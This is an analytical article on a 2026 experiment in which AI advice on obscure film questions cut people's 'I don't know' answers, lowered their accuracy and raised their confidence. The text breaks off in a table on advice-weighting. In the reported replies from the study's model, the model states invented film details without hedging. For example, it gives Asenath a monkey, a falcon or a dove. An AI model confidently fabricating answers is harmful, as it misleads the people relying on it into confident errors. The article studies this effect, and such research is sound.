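# AI advice and the willingness to say "I don't know": the 2026 study by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro

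## What did the study ask, and how was it run?

In July 2026, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro reported five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about films, some with advice from an AI model and some without. The advice was usually wrong. People who had it almost stopped writing "I don't know". When no money depended on the answers, they got about a third as many right as people without the advice, and rated their confidence about two and a half times as high.

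Capraro is an associate professor at the University of Milano-Bicocca and Marcoccia is at the École Normale Supérieure, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, a news report on the study. Quattrociocchi works in the computer science department of Sapienza University of Rome. He is the corresponding author of *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, by Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), on how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) imitate human evaluation. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, people in that research judged reliability by rhetoric, style and emotion, while the models relied on structural traces and on words associated with reputation or ideology. The group calls the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises because a model's text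 sounds plausible. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers looked for that illusion in people's behavior, asking whether someone who doesn't know an answer still admits it when a fluent answer is one click away.

### Why count "I don't know" answers?

Abstaining is sometimes the most useful reply, as when a stranger asked for directions says "sorry, I'm not from here". In the experiments, participants abstained by writing "I don't know" or something like it, leaving the box empty, or typing nonsense. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro call this "judgment suspension".

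A test that records only accuracy can't distinguish a wrong answer from an honest "I don't know", because both score zero. The difference matters because people who admit they don't know can look the answer up, while people who are confident in a wrong answer see no reason to. *Negative emotion can be “more negative” for those with high metacognitive abilities*, a paper on problem-solving, makes the same point, that people who are unaware of a gap in their knowledge have little chance of filling it. Capraro similarly told The Next Web that "I don't know" matters because "it represents the recognition of the limits of our own knowledge."

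Psychologists treat saying "I don't know" as part of metacognition, which involves judging one's own knowledge (monitoring) and acting on that judgment (control). A student who notices before an exam that they haven't learned a chapter is monitoring, and rereading the chapter is control. Abstaining requires both, because a person has to notice that they don't know the answer and then decide not to give one. People with AI advice might abstain less because they stop noticing that they don't know, or because they notice but give the AI's answer anyway, and a count of abstentions can't distinguish these explanations.

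Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgment. For example, a driver might follow the satnav onto a road that is visibly closed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that imperfect aids lead people to make errors of omission (missing a problem because the aid did not flag it) and commission (acting on wrong output). Copying a wrong answer about a film would be a commission error.

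In the nearest earlier study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an optional chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They measured accuracy, whether people consulted the chatbot, whether they followed or overrode it, and how confident they were. Marcoccia and colleagues built their experiments around abstention, which was not among the earlier study's main outcomes.

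### Questions the AI would get wrong

Following good advice is sensible, and that is a problem for anyone who wants to study over-reliance. Suppose the AI had usually been right. A participant who would otherwise have written "I don't know" could read the answer, copy it and be correct, and the drop in abstentions would be good news. To rule this out, the authors looked for questions that people find hard and on which their model would make things up. They settled on small visual details in films:

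1. the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*
2. Agatha's signature hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*
3. the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*
4. the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, an Italian comedy
5. the color of the turtle in *Momo*, an animated film by Enzo d'Alò
6. Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*

The study used Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the company StepFun. The model is generally capable but weaker on obscure facts. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a score of 86.4% on a programming test, but the base version (the model before the training that turns it into an assistant) scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The researchers said they chose the model because it was easy to embed in Qualtrics, their survey software. Participants never saw its name. The commercial models that the researchers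 tried on the study's questions in July 2026 got most of them right.

Here is what the AI offered on the last question, in three replies that the authors saved and reused:

- Asenath has a small monkey, a female capuchin that she keeps as a companion.
- Asenath has a falcon, and she looks after it in several scenes.
- Asenath has a dove, which appears throughout the story as a symbol of peace and hope.

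The right answer is a cat, though the authors also accepted a grey, brown or Egyptian cat, or a cat named Akia. All three replies are false, include invented supporting detail, and contain no hedging.

The authors kept three replies for each of the six questions, eighteen in all. Sixteen are wrong according to the accepted answers. Of the other two, one correctly says the turtle is green, and one says the *Beckham* team wears white with dark blue trim. The trim should be red, but the reply counts as correct because "white" was on the list of acceptable answers.

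The researchers made the AI nearly always wrong so that, if people abstained less, nobody could attribute this to their having learned the answers. But participants had little way of telling that the advice was bad unless they remembered the film. Someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots might reasonably expect another one, so relying on the AI was not necessarily foolish at the time, even though it usually led to a wrong answer.

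Part of the fall in accuracy is also built into the design, because anyone who copies from a source that is wrong sixteen times out of eighteen will score badly. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro could not know in advance how many people would copy it, or whether they would keep admitting ignorance.

### The five experiments

All five studies ran online with people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in research. Base pay was £0.30. Everyone got the same six questions and could decline to answer any of them. The authors randomly assigned people to an AI group or a no-AI group. In Studies 2 to 4, they also randomly assigned half of each group to a version with money at stake.

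| Study | People analyzed | AI advice | Stakes | Confidence ratings | Preregistered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | None | No | Yes |
| 1b | 310 | Stored answers, on request | None | No | No |
| 2 | 812 | Stored answers, on request | For half, explained before the task | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 843 | Stored answers, on request | For half, repeated at every question | No | Yes |
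| 4 | 853 | Stored answers, shown automatically | For half, repeated at every question | No | Yes |

Access to the AI was assigned at random, so a difference between the groups is an effect of having access. The AI group in Studies 1a to 3 therefore includes everyone given access, even people who never asked for advice. Comparing those who asked with those who didn't would mix up the effect of the advice with the effect of whatever made people want it.

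In Study 1a, the model ran live. When participants chose to consult it, the question went to Step 3.5 Flash with an instruction to answer briefly, the reply appeared on the screen, and participants then typed their own answer. A live model can respond slowly or not at all under heavy load, and a participant whose request failed would have asked for help and got none. If anything, such failures make the AI group look more like the no-AI group and shrink the measured effect. Study 1b avoided this problem by using saved replies. Participants still had to ask, but then saw one of three saved replies to that question, picked at random. The later studies used the same replies, so four of the five experiments rest on eighteen short texts. Everyone who asked got a complete, well-formed answer, but there was very little variety in what people read.

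Study 2 added financial stakes. Participants with stakes gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by abstaining, so they could earn at most 60 cents on top of the base pay. This was also the only study in which participants rated their confidence in their answer, from 0 to 100, after every question. Those who had just abstained gave a rating too, but it isn't clear what their ratings mean, since someone certain of not knowing could choose either 0 or 100. Study 3 dropped the ratings and put a reminder of the payment rule next to every question.

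In Study 4, everyone in the AI group saw an AI answer beside each question, whether or not they wanted one. In the earlier studies, participants had to press a button to see the advice, and those who pressed it might already have been leaning towards giving an answer. Showing the advice automatically addresses that concern. It is also closer to how many people now see AI answers, at the top of search results they opened for some other reason.

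A power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, gave a minimum of 254 participants for Study 1a and 648 for each of Studies 2 to 4. The researchers aimed for 300 and 800, respectively, but slightly more people finished because some completed the survey without registering their submission on Prolific. The researchers removed 72 repeat submissions across the five studies, keeping each participant's first. From Study 1b onward, they recruited only in the United States and excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier study.

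They preregistered every study except 1b, which they considered almost identical to 1a. To preregister a study is to file its hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data, so that the researchers cannot choose their prediction after seeing the result. It is worth knowing what they filed. For Study 1a the prediction was the obvious one, that the AI group would abstain less. For Studies 2 to 4 the main prediction was about the interplay of AI and money, and the authors tested it with a linear regression:

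abstention = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × stakes + b₃ × (AI × stakes)

Abstention is the share of the six questions on which a participant abstained. "AI" equals 1 for people in the AI group and 0 for everyone else, and "stakes" equals 1 for people with money at stake and 0 for everyone else. So b₀ is the average abstention with neither AI nor money, b₁ is the effect of AI without money, b₂ is the effect of money without AI, and b₃ is how much the effect of money changes when AI is available. The authors expected stakes to make people without AI abstain more and AI to weaken that effect, which would make b₃ negative.

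The comparisons of accuracy and confidence were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to a prediction about them. Two of the three main findings come from these comparisons, but the gaps were wide enough that this is a small concern.

### How the authors coded the answers

Participants responded in free text, and two authors coded each response by hand as an answer or an abstention. Blank boxes, random typing, and statements such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" counted as abstentions. Any real attempt counted as an answer, including a hedged guess such as "green?". In Studies 2 to 4, the two authors also marked answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy is the share of all six questions that a person got right, so an abstention lowers it as much as a mistake does.

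The two coders reported almost complete agreement and settled the few differences by discussion. They had planned a further check with two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped it after finding both unreliable at the task.

This rule is simple enough to apply consistently, but it loses information. It treats "green?" and "green" as equally committed answers. If people without AI hedged their guesses more often, which seems likely, the count understates how much doubt they expressed.

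The opposite problem seems more serious. Empty boxes and keyboard mashing may have nothing to do with recognizing the limits of one's knowledge. Someone hurrying through a 30p survey would leave the box empty or type "asdf" when there is no AI, and copy whatever the model suggests when there is. Their willingness to admit ignorance would appear to have collapsed, even though they weren't thinking about the question in either case. How much this matters depends on how many abstentions were blanks or junk rather than an explicit "I don't know", and the abstention rates in the study's tables combine the two.

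The authors also do not say whether the coders knew which group each answer came from. Coders who know this can unintentionally favor the result they expect. Perfect blinding was probably impossible, since an answer about a capuchin monkey reveals its group. The risk of bias looks small for abstention, because "I don't know" is hard to misread, but larger for accuracy. Monica's vehicle is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, and the authors' list of acceptable answers includes "an old car" and "a car". In one of the stored AI replies, she has an older-model Fiat 500. A participant who read that and typed "an old car" would earn the point, while one who typed "a Fiat" presumably would not. The coder would have to decide how to score "an old Fiat car".

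## How far did "I don't know" answers, accuracy and confidence move?

Access to AI advice sharply reduced abstention in all five experiments. When no money was at stake, people abstained on these shares of the questions:

| Study | How people got the AI's answer | No-AI group | AI group | Fall in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | On request, live | 35.7% | 6.4% | 29.3 |
| 1b | On request, stored | 43.6% | 2.6% | 41.0 |
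| 2 | On request, stored | 17.3% | 1.4% | 15.9 |
| 3 | On request, stored | 31.7% | 1.7% | 30.0 |
| 4 | Shown automatically | 34.5% | 1.2% | 33.3 |

In Study 1b, people without AI abstained on an average of 2.6 of the six questions. The AI group had about one abstention for every six people. Abstentions were 92% to 97% lower with AI in Studies 1b to 4, and 82% lower in Study 1a (our calculation).

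Chance is very unlikely to explain falls this large. The researchers calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true fall was at least 23.5 points in Study 1a and 34.2 in Study 1b. Even the smallest fall, in Study 2, is nearly seven times its standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new people. Psychologists usually call a result significant when that ratio is about two or more.

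Abstention fell whether or not people had to ask for the AI's advice. It fell by 30 points in Study 3, where they had to ask, and by 33 points in Study 4, which was the same except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

Study 1a had the most abstentions in the AI group, perhaps because some requests to the live model failed.

In Studies 1a, 1b, 3 and 4, people with neither AI nor stakes all did the same task, but they abstained on 32% to 44% of the questions, depending on the study. Some of that variation is chance, since each group had only about 150 to 210 people, and some may come from recruitment, which was not limited to the United States until Study 1b. The four figures average 36% (our calculation), and most news reports used the highest, 44%.

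Study 2 is the outlier, with an abstention rate of only 17% in the no-AI group. The authors suggest that the confidence ratings may have encouraged guessing. This seems plausible, because people asked to rate their confidence in an answer may feel that they ought to have an answer. The rating also gives them another way to express doubt, since they can type "green" and rate their confidence at 5 out of 100.

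### Where the headline figures come from

News reports mostly said that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30 to 76. These figures all match the study's results, but they come from different experiments.

| Headline figure | What it measures | Where it comes from | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44% to 3% | Share of responses that were abstentions | Study 1b | 310 |
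| 27% to 9% | Share of responses that were correct | Studies 2, 3 and 4 pooled, without stakes | 1,224 |
| 30 to 76 | Average confidence rating, from 0 to 100 | Study 2, without stakes | 388 |

(The numbers of people in the last two rows are our calculation from the study's tables.)

Abstention fell from 44% to 3% in Study 1b, where participants did not rate their confidence. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 in a different experiment, where abstention fell from 17% to 1%. The authors report accuracy only for Studies 2 to 4.

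The Next Web nevertheless presented the three pairs as if they came from a single comparison. So did ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* and *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the AI incident database kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

Combining the figures makes people without AI look more careful than they were, and so exaggerates how many extra mistakes came with the AI. Abstaining on 44% of questions and answering 27% correctly would leave only 29% wrong. In the three experiments where the authors scored the answers, people without AI or stakes were wrong on between 38% and 55% of questions (our calculation).

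The Next Web combined figures in the same way when it reported that money raised abstention with AI from 3% to 8%. The 3% is from Study 1b, which did not test the effect of stakes. The 8% matches Study 3, where the figure without stakes was 1.7%.

Another mistake is to treat shares of responses as shares of people. TechRadar's *For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important* (2026) reported that only 3% of participants with AI were willing to say "I don't know", against 44% of those without it. The 2.6% in Study 1b is a share of all responses in the AI group, where each person gave six. If every abstention came from a different person, nearly 16% of the group abstained at least once. TechRadar's version would be right only if everyone who abstained did so on all six questions. By the same reasoning, at least 44% of the no-AI group abstained at least once, and possibly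 everyone did.

The AI group's average confidence rating was 76 on a scale from 0 to 100. The Next Web and ProPakistani both wrote that confidence rose "from 30% to 76%", which could be misread as meaning that 76% of people were confident. Everyone might have chosen a rating near 76, or half might have averaged 100 and the other half 52.

The paper's abstract says confidence "nearly doubled", while its discussion section says it was roughly two and a half times as high. The discussion is right about people without money at stake, because 75.9 divided by 29.6 is 2.56. The abstract's wording would fit the people in Study 2 with money at stake, whose average was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it, a ratio of 1.95. Capraro's summary for The Next Web, "twice as confident", is on the low side for the figures printed next to it, and the OECD entry's "more than doubled" is accurate.

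The ratio depends on where the scale starts, so the difference is easier to interpret. It is 46 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41 to 52 (our calculation). This effect is very large, but it comes from a single experiment, whereas the fall in accuracy appeared in three.

Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* appears to describe the same study but credits it to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. It also says that accuracy "stagnated", when it fell by two-thirds. ProPakistani's headline overstates the finding, because the drop in accuracy measures what happens when people have a bad source and doesn't show that they became less intelligent.

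### What happened to the answers

Study 2, the only experiment with all three measures, is the best place to see how they fit together. Every response was an abstention, a correct answer or a wrong answer. The authors' tables give the first two, so the share of wrong answers is whatever remains (our calculation). Here are the results without stakes, with Studies 3 and 4 for comparison:

| Study | Group | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
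| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No AI | 17.3% | 27.6% | 55.1% |
| 2 | AI | 1.4% | 10.0% | 88.6% |
| 3 | No AI | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| 3 | AI | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| 4 | No AI | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
| 4 | AI | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |

In Study 2, wrong answers rose by 33.5 points, the sum of a 15.9-point fall in abstentions and a 17.6-point fall in correct answers. In Studies 3 and 4, where people without AI abstained more, the fall in abstentions accounts for nearly two-thirds of the rise in wrong answers.

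Accuracy fell from 27.6% to 10.0% because some people who would have answered correctly did not. The drop in "I don't know" answers can't explain the fall, since an abstention and a wrong answer both count as zero and replacing one with the other leaves accuracy unchanged.

No participant answered the same question both with and without AI. But participants were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should on average have known equally much about films and been equally willing to guess. Without AI, the AI group would therefore have got about 27.6% of the questions right, as the no-AI group did, rather than the 10.0% it got with AI.

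Accuracy fell by 17.6 points, so the AI did more than give answers to people who had none. If it had done only that, accuracy would have held steady or risen slightly, because two of the eighteen stored replies counted as correct. In at least 17.6 of every 100 responses, then, access to AI replaced what would have been a correct answer with something else. At most 1.4 of those can have become abstentions, because the AI group abstained in only 1.4 of every 100 responses. The other 16.2 or more became errors. That is well over half of the correct answers the group would otherwise have given (our calculation, with a margin of about three points either way for sampling error).

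The true number of correct answers lost could be higher, because the experiment measures only the net loss. Someone with no idea about the turtle in *Momo* might have gained a point by copying the one stored reply that said "green", and each such gain offsets a correct answer lost elsewhere. The experiment also can't identify which people lost correct answers.

A correct answer also doesn't always mean that the person knew it. The authors accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle, and either white or red for the *Beckham* uniform, so a sensible guess had a fair chance of being right. Some people may have found an answer online, and the authors did not record whether participants checked other sources. An AI group member who would have guessed "green" but instead copied "yellow with black patterns" lost a correct answer, but it would be hard to say that the AI had overwritten a memory of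 the film. The authors allow for this when they write of answers people "knew, or could have reached".

The split also gives some support to the authors' explanation for the low abstention rate in Study 2, that the confidence ratings led people to guess at questions they would otherwise have left. Without AI, people got about 27% to 28% of questions right in all three experiments. But in Study 2 they abstained about half as often as in the other two, and the additional answers were almost all wrong. Compared with Study 3, the abstention rate was 14.4 points lower and the error rate 14.6 points higher. The samples were different, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that people in Studies 3 and 4 gave up few correct answers by abstaining.

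Participants gave less reliable answers with AI than without it. Excluding "I don't know" responses, 33% of answers without AI were correct in Study 2, and about 41% in Studies 3 and 4. With AI, between 7% and 11% were correct (our calculation). In Study 4, participants without AI said "I don't know" about a third of the time. Those with AI almost always gave an answer, and about 7% of their answers were correct.

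### Confidence compared with accuracy

In Study 2, the average confidence rating rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of questions people got right fell from 27.6% to 10.0%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2 points to about 66.

The averages don't establish that people were well calibrated without the AI. Well-calibrated people are right about 80% of the time when they rate their confidence at 80, and about 20% of the time when they rate it at 20. Average accuracy and average confidence can match even when people are more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. For example, someone might get two of the six questions right, rate their confidence in those two answers at 0, and rate it at 50 for each of the four wrong ones. Their accuracy and average confidence would both be about 33.

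The confidence scale adds some uncertainty too. The researchers didn't tell people that 30 should mean three chances in ten, so one person's 30 might be another's 50. This matters for a gap of 2 points, which could easily be a coincidence, but it can't plausibly explain a gap of 66. However people understood the scale, the AI group reported far higher confidence than the no-AI group while getting far fewer questions right.

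The difference in confidence between the groups may have another explanation. The averages include the ratings that people gave after abstaining. If those ratings were very low, they would have lowered the no-AI group's average but barely affected the AI group's, because that group had hardly any abstentions. The people who gave answers may have been equally confident in both groups.

Simple arithmetic rules this out. Suppose that everyone in the no-AI group who abstained gave a rating of 0, the lowest possible. Abstentions made up 17.3% of responses, so the other 82.7% would have to produce the whole average by themselves:

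0.173 × 0 + 0.827 × (average rating for answers given) = 29.6

We calculate that the average rating for answers given is about 36. In the AI group, abstentions were so rare that this average must be between about 75 and 77, whatever ratings the abstainers chose. Excluding abstentions therefore still leaves at least 39 points of the 46-point difference.

The AI group's average confidence in its answers was about twice as high as the no-AI group's, even though this comparison should, if anything, make the no-AI group look more confident. People without AI could skip the questions they felt least sure about, while people with AI answered nearly everything, including many questions they would otherwise have skipped.

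The same calculation makes the close match between confidence and accuracy without AI less secure. If people who answered "I don't know" all rated their confidence at 0, average confidence in the other answers was 36, still close to the 33% of those answers that were right. But if they all chose 100, meaning they were certain they didn't know, that average would be only 15, and people without AI would have been markedly underconfident.

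## Did paying for correct answers bring "I don't know" back?

Paying for correct answers brought "I don't know" back only slightly. In Studies 2 to 4 of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), half of the participants had 10 cents at stake on each answer. Of these, people with AI advice abstained on 2% to 8% of the questions, and people without it on 21% to 41%.

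The payment rule, under which abstaining costs nothing, sets a precise answering threshold. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to earn:

10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

This is zero when p is 0.5. A person who is 70% sure gains 4 cents on average by answering, and one who is 30% sure loses 4 cents on average. So anyone who wants to earn the most should answer only when they are at least 50% sure.

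*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same kind of rule for testing AI models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the test demands. A penalty equal to the reward makes t 50%, while a penalty nine times the reward makes it 90%. The film study therefore asked for only modest caution. Here is how often people abstained:

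| Study | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 17.3% | 21.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 34.5% | 39.3% | 1.2% | 7.1% |

In Study 2, paying for correct answers made no significant difference to how often people said "I don't know", with or without AI advice. The researchers suspected that participants hadn't kept the payment rule in mind because it was explained only once. Study 3 added reminders and dropped the confidence ratings. This time, payment raised abstention by about 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, though it isn't clear which of the two changes made the difference. In Study 4, payment again raised abstention by about 6 points with AI, but the 5-point rise without AI could be chance.

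Even when participants were paid for correct answers, the AI group said "I don't know" only about a fifth as often as the no-AI group in Studies 3 and 4, and less than a tenth as often in Study 2 (our calculation).

### The prediction that failed

The authors had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money, making b₃, the interaction term in their regression, negative. Koriat and Goldsmith had found in research on memory that people withhold more answers when the penalty for errors is higher, but the authors thought the temptation to use a ready-made answer might override this tendency.

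In Study 3, stakes raised abstention by 8.9 points in the no-AI group. If they had done the same in the AI group, abstention there would have gone from 1.7% to 10.6%. It went to 7.8%, which makes b₃ −2.8 points. That is in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about half the time (p = .506). The estimate was −3.4 points in Study 2 (p = .312) and +1.2 points in Study 4 (p = .784). The usual cutoff for significance is .05, so the prediction failed all three times. (In one passage the authors give .274 for Study 2, a figure that also appears in their confidence results and looks like a copying error.)

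The data are too imprecise to support Marcoccia and colleagues' conclusion that AI and stakes acted largely independently. In Study 3, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction between them (b₃) runs from about −11 to +5 points (our calculation), so AI could have halved the effect of stakes without the test detecting it. Abstention in the AI group still rose clearly with stakes in Studies 3 and 4, so AI did not cancel the effect completely.

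The samples were large, but the authors chose their size to detect an interaction that is "small" by statistical convention, which in Study 3 is about 17 points (our calculation). The whole effect of stakes was 9 points, so AI could hardly have reduced it by 17.

Whether AI blunted the effect of stakes also depends on the scale. In Study 3, stakes multiplied abstention by 1.3 without AI and by more than 4 with it, so the proportional effect was larger with AI. But abstention with AI started very low, and even with stakes, the AI group gave fewer than half as many "I don't know" answers as the group without AI.

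### Money improved accuracy more reliably

Stakes raised the AI group's accuracy in all three experiments:

| Study | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |

Without AI advice, accuracy rose with incentives only in Study 2. The interaction between AI and stakes was significant for accuracy in Studies 3 and 4 (p = .026 and .011), although these comparisons were exploratory. When discussing Study 4, the authors write at one point that incentives helped when AI advice was "unavailable". But in their table, accuracy doubled in the group with AI and stayed at 27.1% in the group without it, so they presumably meant "available".

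Everyone's advice came from the same stored replies, so it was no better when money was at stake. But people with money at stake asked for it less often. Average requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 of the six questions in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. This can't be the whole explanation for their higher accuracy, because in Study 4 the advice appeared automatically and accuracy still doubled. People with money at stake must also have gone against the advice more often.

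Some participants may have looked the answer up. If that had been common, accuracy should also have risen among people without AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 it didn't. A strange answer from the AI may still have prompted some people to search.

### What the answers cost

A participant's expected earnings over the six questions are 60 cents multiplied by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. In Study 3, people without AI were right on 26.9% of questions and wrong on 32.4%. People with AI were right on 16.0% and wrong on 76.2%:

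- No AI: 60 × (0.269 − 0.324) = about −3 cents
- AI: 60 × (0.160 − 0.762) = about −36 cents

Anyone who abstained on every question would have finished with zero. The same calculation gives −7 cents without AI and −38 cents with AI in Study 2, and −4 cents without AI and −39 cents with AI in Study 4. We calculated all these figures ourselves.

Both groups therefore answered too often, but the no-AI group came fairly close to breaking even. When its members answered in Study 3, they were right 45% of the time, compared with 17% for the AI group. Someone who copied the AI's reply to all six questions could expect to lose about 47 cents, so the AI group did only moderately better than that.

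People in the AI group don't seem to have thought they were taking bad bets. In Study 2, their average confidence with stakes was 73.5, far above the 50 needed to justify answering under the payment rule, and not significantly lower than the 75.9 without stakes. If they meant those ratings as probabilities, answering was the right choice given what they believed.

The no-AI group's results are more puzzling. Its average confidence was 37.7 with stakes, up from 29.6 without them. Even if everyone who abstained rated their confidence 0, average confidence in the answers given would be only 48 (our calculation). By their own ratings, people without AI answered some questions when they should have abstained.

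### Could anyone really lose money?

The authors do not say whether or how they collected losses. Prolific's *Can researchers offer gift cards or vouchers as payment?* gives the platform's minimum hourly pay as £6.00 or $8.00. At that rate, the 30p base fee is worth 40 cents, and an average loss of 36 cents would have taken 90% of it.

But Prolific does not let researchers reduce a payment after publishing a study on the platform, or recover a bonus after paying it. The researchers could have subtracted losses from a participant's gains or from a starting bonus, though they don't mention a starting bonus.

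If they subtracted losses only from gains, the worst possible bonus was zero, the same as for abstaining every time, and the 50% rule would no longer hold. Under the payment rule as stated, someone with a 30% chance of being right on each question would lose 24 cents on average by guessing at all six. If the bonus couldn't go below zero, they would gain nearly 2 cents on average (our calculation), because an unlucky run would cost them nothing.

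Participants' beliefs while answering matter more than what the researchers later paid. A newcomer might have believed the threat of losses, while an experienced participant might have known that the base fee was safe. Such doubts would have weakened the incentive for everyone with money at stake, so they may help explain why money had so little effect. They don't explain why people with AI abstained so much less than people without it, since both groups faced the same rule.

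### Willingness or capacity?

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the stakes results that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity." They argue that people can use their own judgment when they have a reason to. If AI had left people unable to tell when they didn't know something, 10 cents could not have made them abstain more or override the advice more often.

This is convincing for the answers that changed. But in Study 3, a 33-point gap between the groups remained even with money at stake. The gap could reflect people who knew they were guessing and answered anyway, or people who never noticed that they didn't know. The paper's conclusion would be much better supported if money had closed the gap.

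One reply is that 10 cents is too little to make anyone think hard. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, offer a model of how this could work. Suppose that working out an answer costs effort worth λ, a correct answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β. A rational person will accept the AI's answer whenever

P(AI is right) ≥ P(I am right) − λ / (γ + β)

If a correct answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, someone who values the effort saved by copying at 2 cents would accept an AI answer up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. With a 45% chance of being right unaided, they would accept an answer from an AI that they thought was right only 35% of the time. Smaller stakes make copying more attractive.

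In the film study, however, leaving the box empty took less work than requesting advice and typing it in. It was also a better choice than copying an answer that was only 35% likely to be right. So laziness is a poor explanation for why the AI group kept answering once wrong answers carried a penalty. A better explanation is that they mistakenly believed the AI was probably right.

Small payments can change how people use AI. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with AI advice, and normally paid 6p for a correct answer. When they paid 3p, plus a 3p bonus for getting the answer right without simply accepting the AI's suggestion, people accepted 13.0% of suggestions outright, down from 50.5%. With a 6p bonus offered only where the AI was unsure, they accepted 19.9%. Part of the drop came from people who chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to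 collect the bonus. Average accuracy barely changed, from 64.3% under normal pay to 63.2% with the 3p bonus and 65.3% with the 6p bonus.

These bonuses rewarded people for not accepting the AI's suggestion, even if they thought it was correct. The film study paid only for correct answers, so people who trusted the AI had no reason to abstain.

It is unclear whether larger payments would have brought "I don't know" back. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi, without AI, on reasoning problems that people often get wrong. Some could earn up to $1.30 and others up to $130, more than a typical month's income for them. The larger prize made people spend about 40% longer on the problems, but performance improved significantly on only one of six tasks. Enke and colleagues suggest that many of these problems require skills that people can't gain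 by trying harder. Saying "I don't know" takes much less skill, so larger payments might increase abstention more than they improved reasoning, but they would still have to make people doubt answers they believe.

Feedback might give people a more direct reason to distrust the AI, because someone who copies its answer immediately learns if it was wrong. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share of its wrong answers that they overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. Shaw and Nave did not test the money and the feedback separately, so either could have produced the improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues describe no such feedback in their experiments, so a participant who trusted the AI on the first question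 could reach the sixth without learning that it had been wrong.

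## Did participants weigh the AI's answer or simply adopt it?

Capraro reportedly said that participants' behavior looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". This sentence is not in the preprint, but Marcoccia and colleagues similarly write there that people seemed to stop deliberating once they had a fluent answer, without weighing it against their own view.

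Suppose you vaguely remember that Asenath has a cat, and the AI says she has a monkey. You could integrate the AI's answer as a second opinion, asking which answer is more likely to be right, or you could outsource the question and just type "monkey". But you might also type "monkey" after weighing both answers, so typing it doesn't show which you did.

### How researchers measure the use of advice

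Researchers usually ask people for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate, and then let them revise their own. The weight someone gives to the advice is the share of the distance they move towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If you guess that a film lasts 90 minutes, an adviser says 120, and you settle on 100, your weight on the advice is 10/30, or a third. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it gives 1.

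People typically move about a third of the way. Marcoccia and colleagues take this figure from Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review of research on advice-taking, and add that people would do better to average the two estimates. Averaging helps because two people's errors partly cancel out. Here is the average squared error for different weights, as a multiple of what it would be without advice (our calculation, assuming that the two people's errors are unrelated and that neither tends to guess too high or too low):

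| Weight on the advice | Adviser as accurate as you | Adviser whose typical error is half yours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

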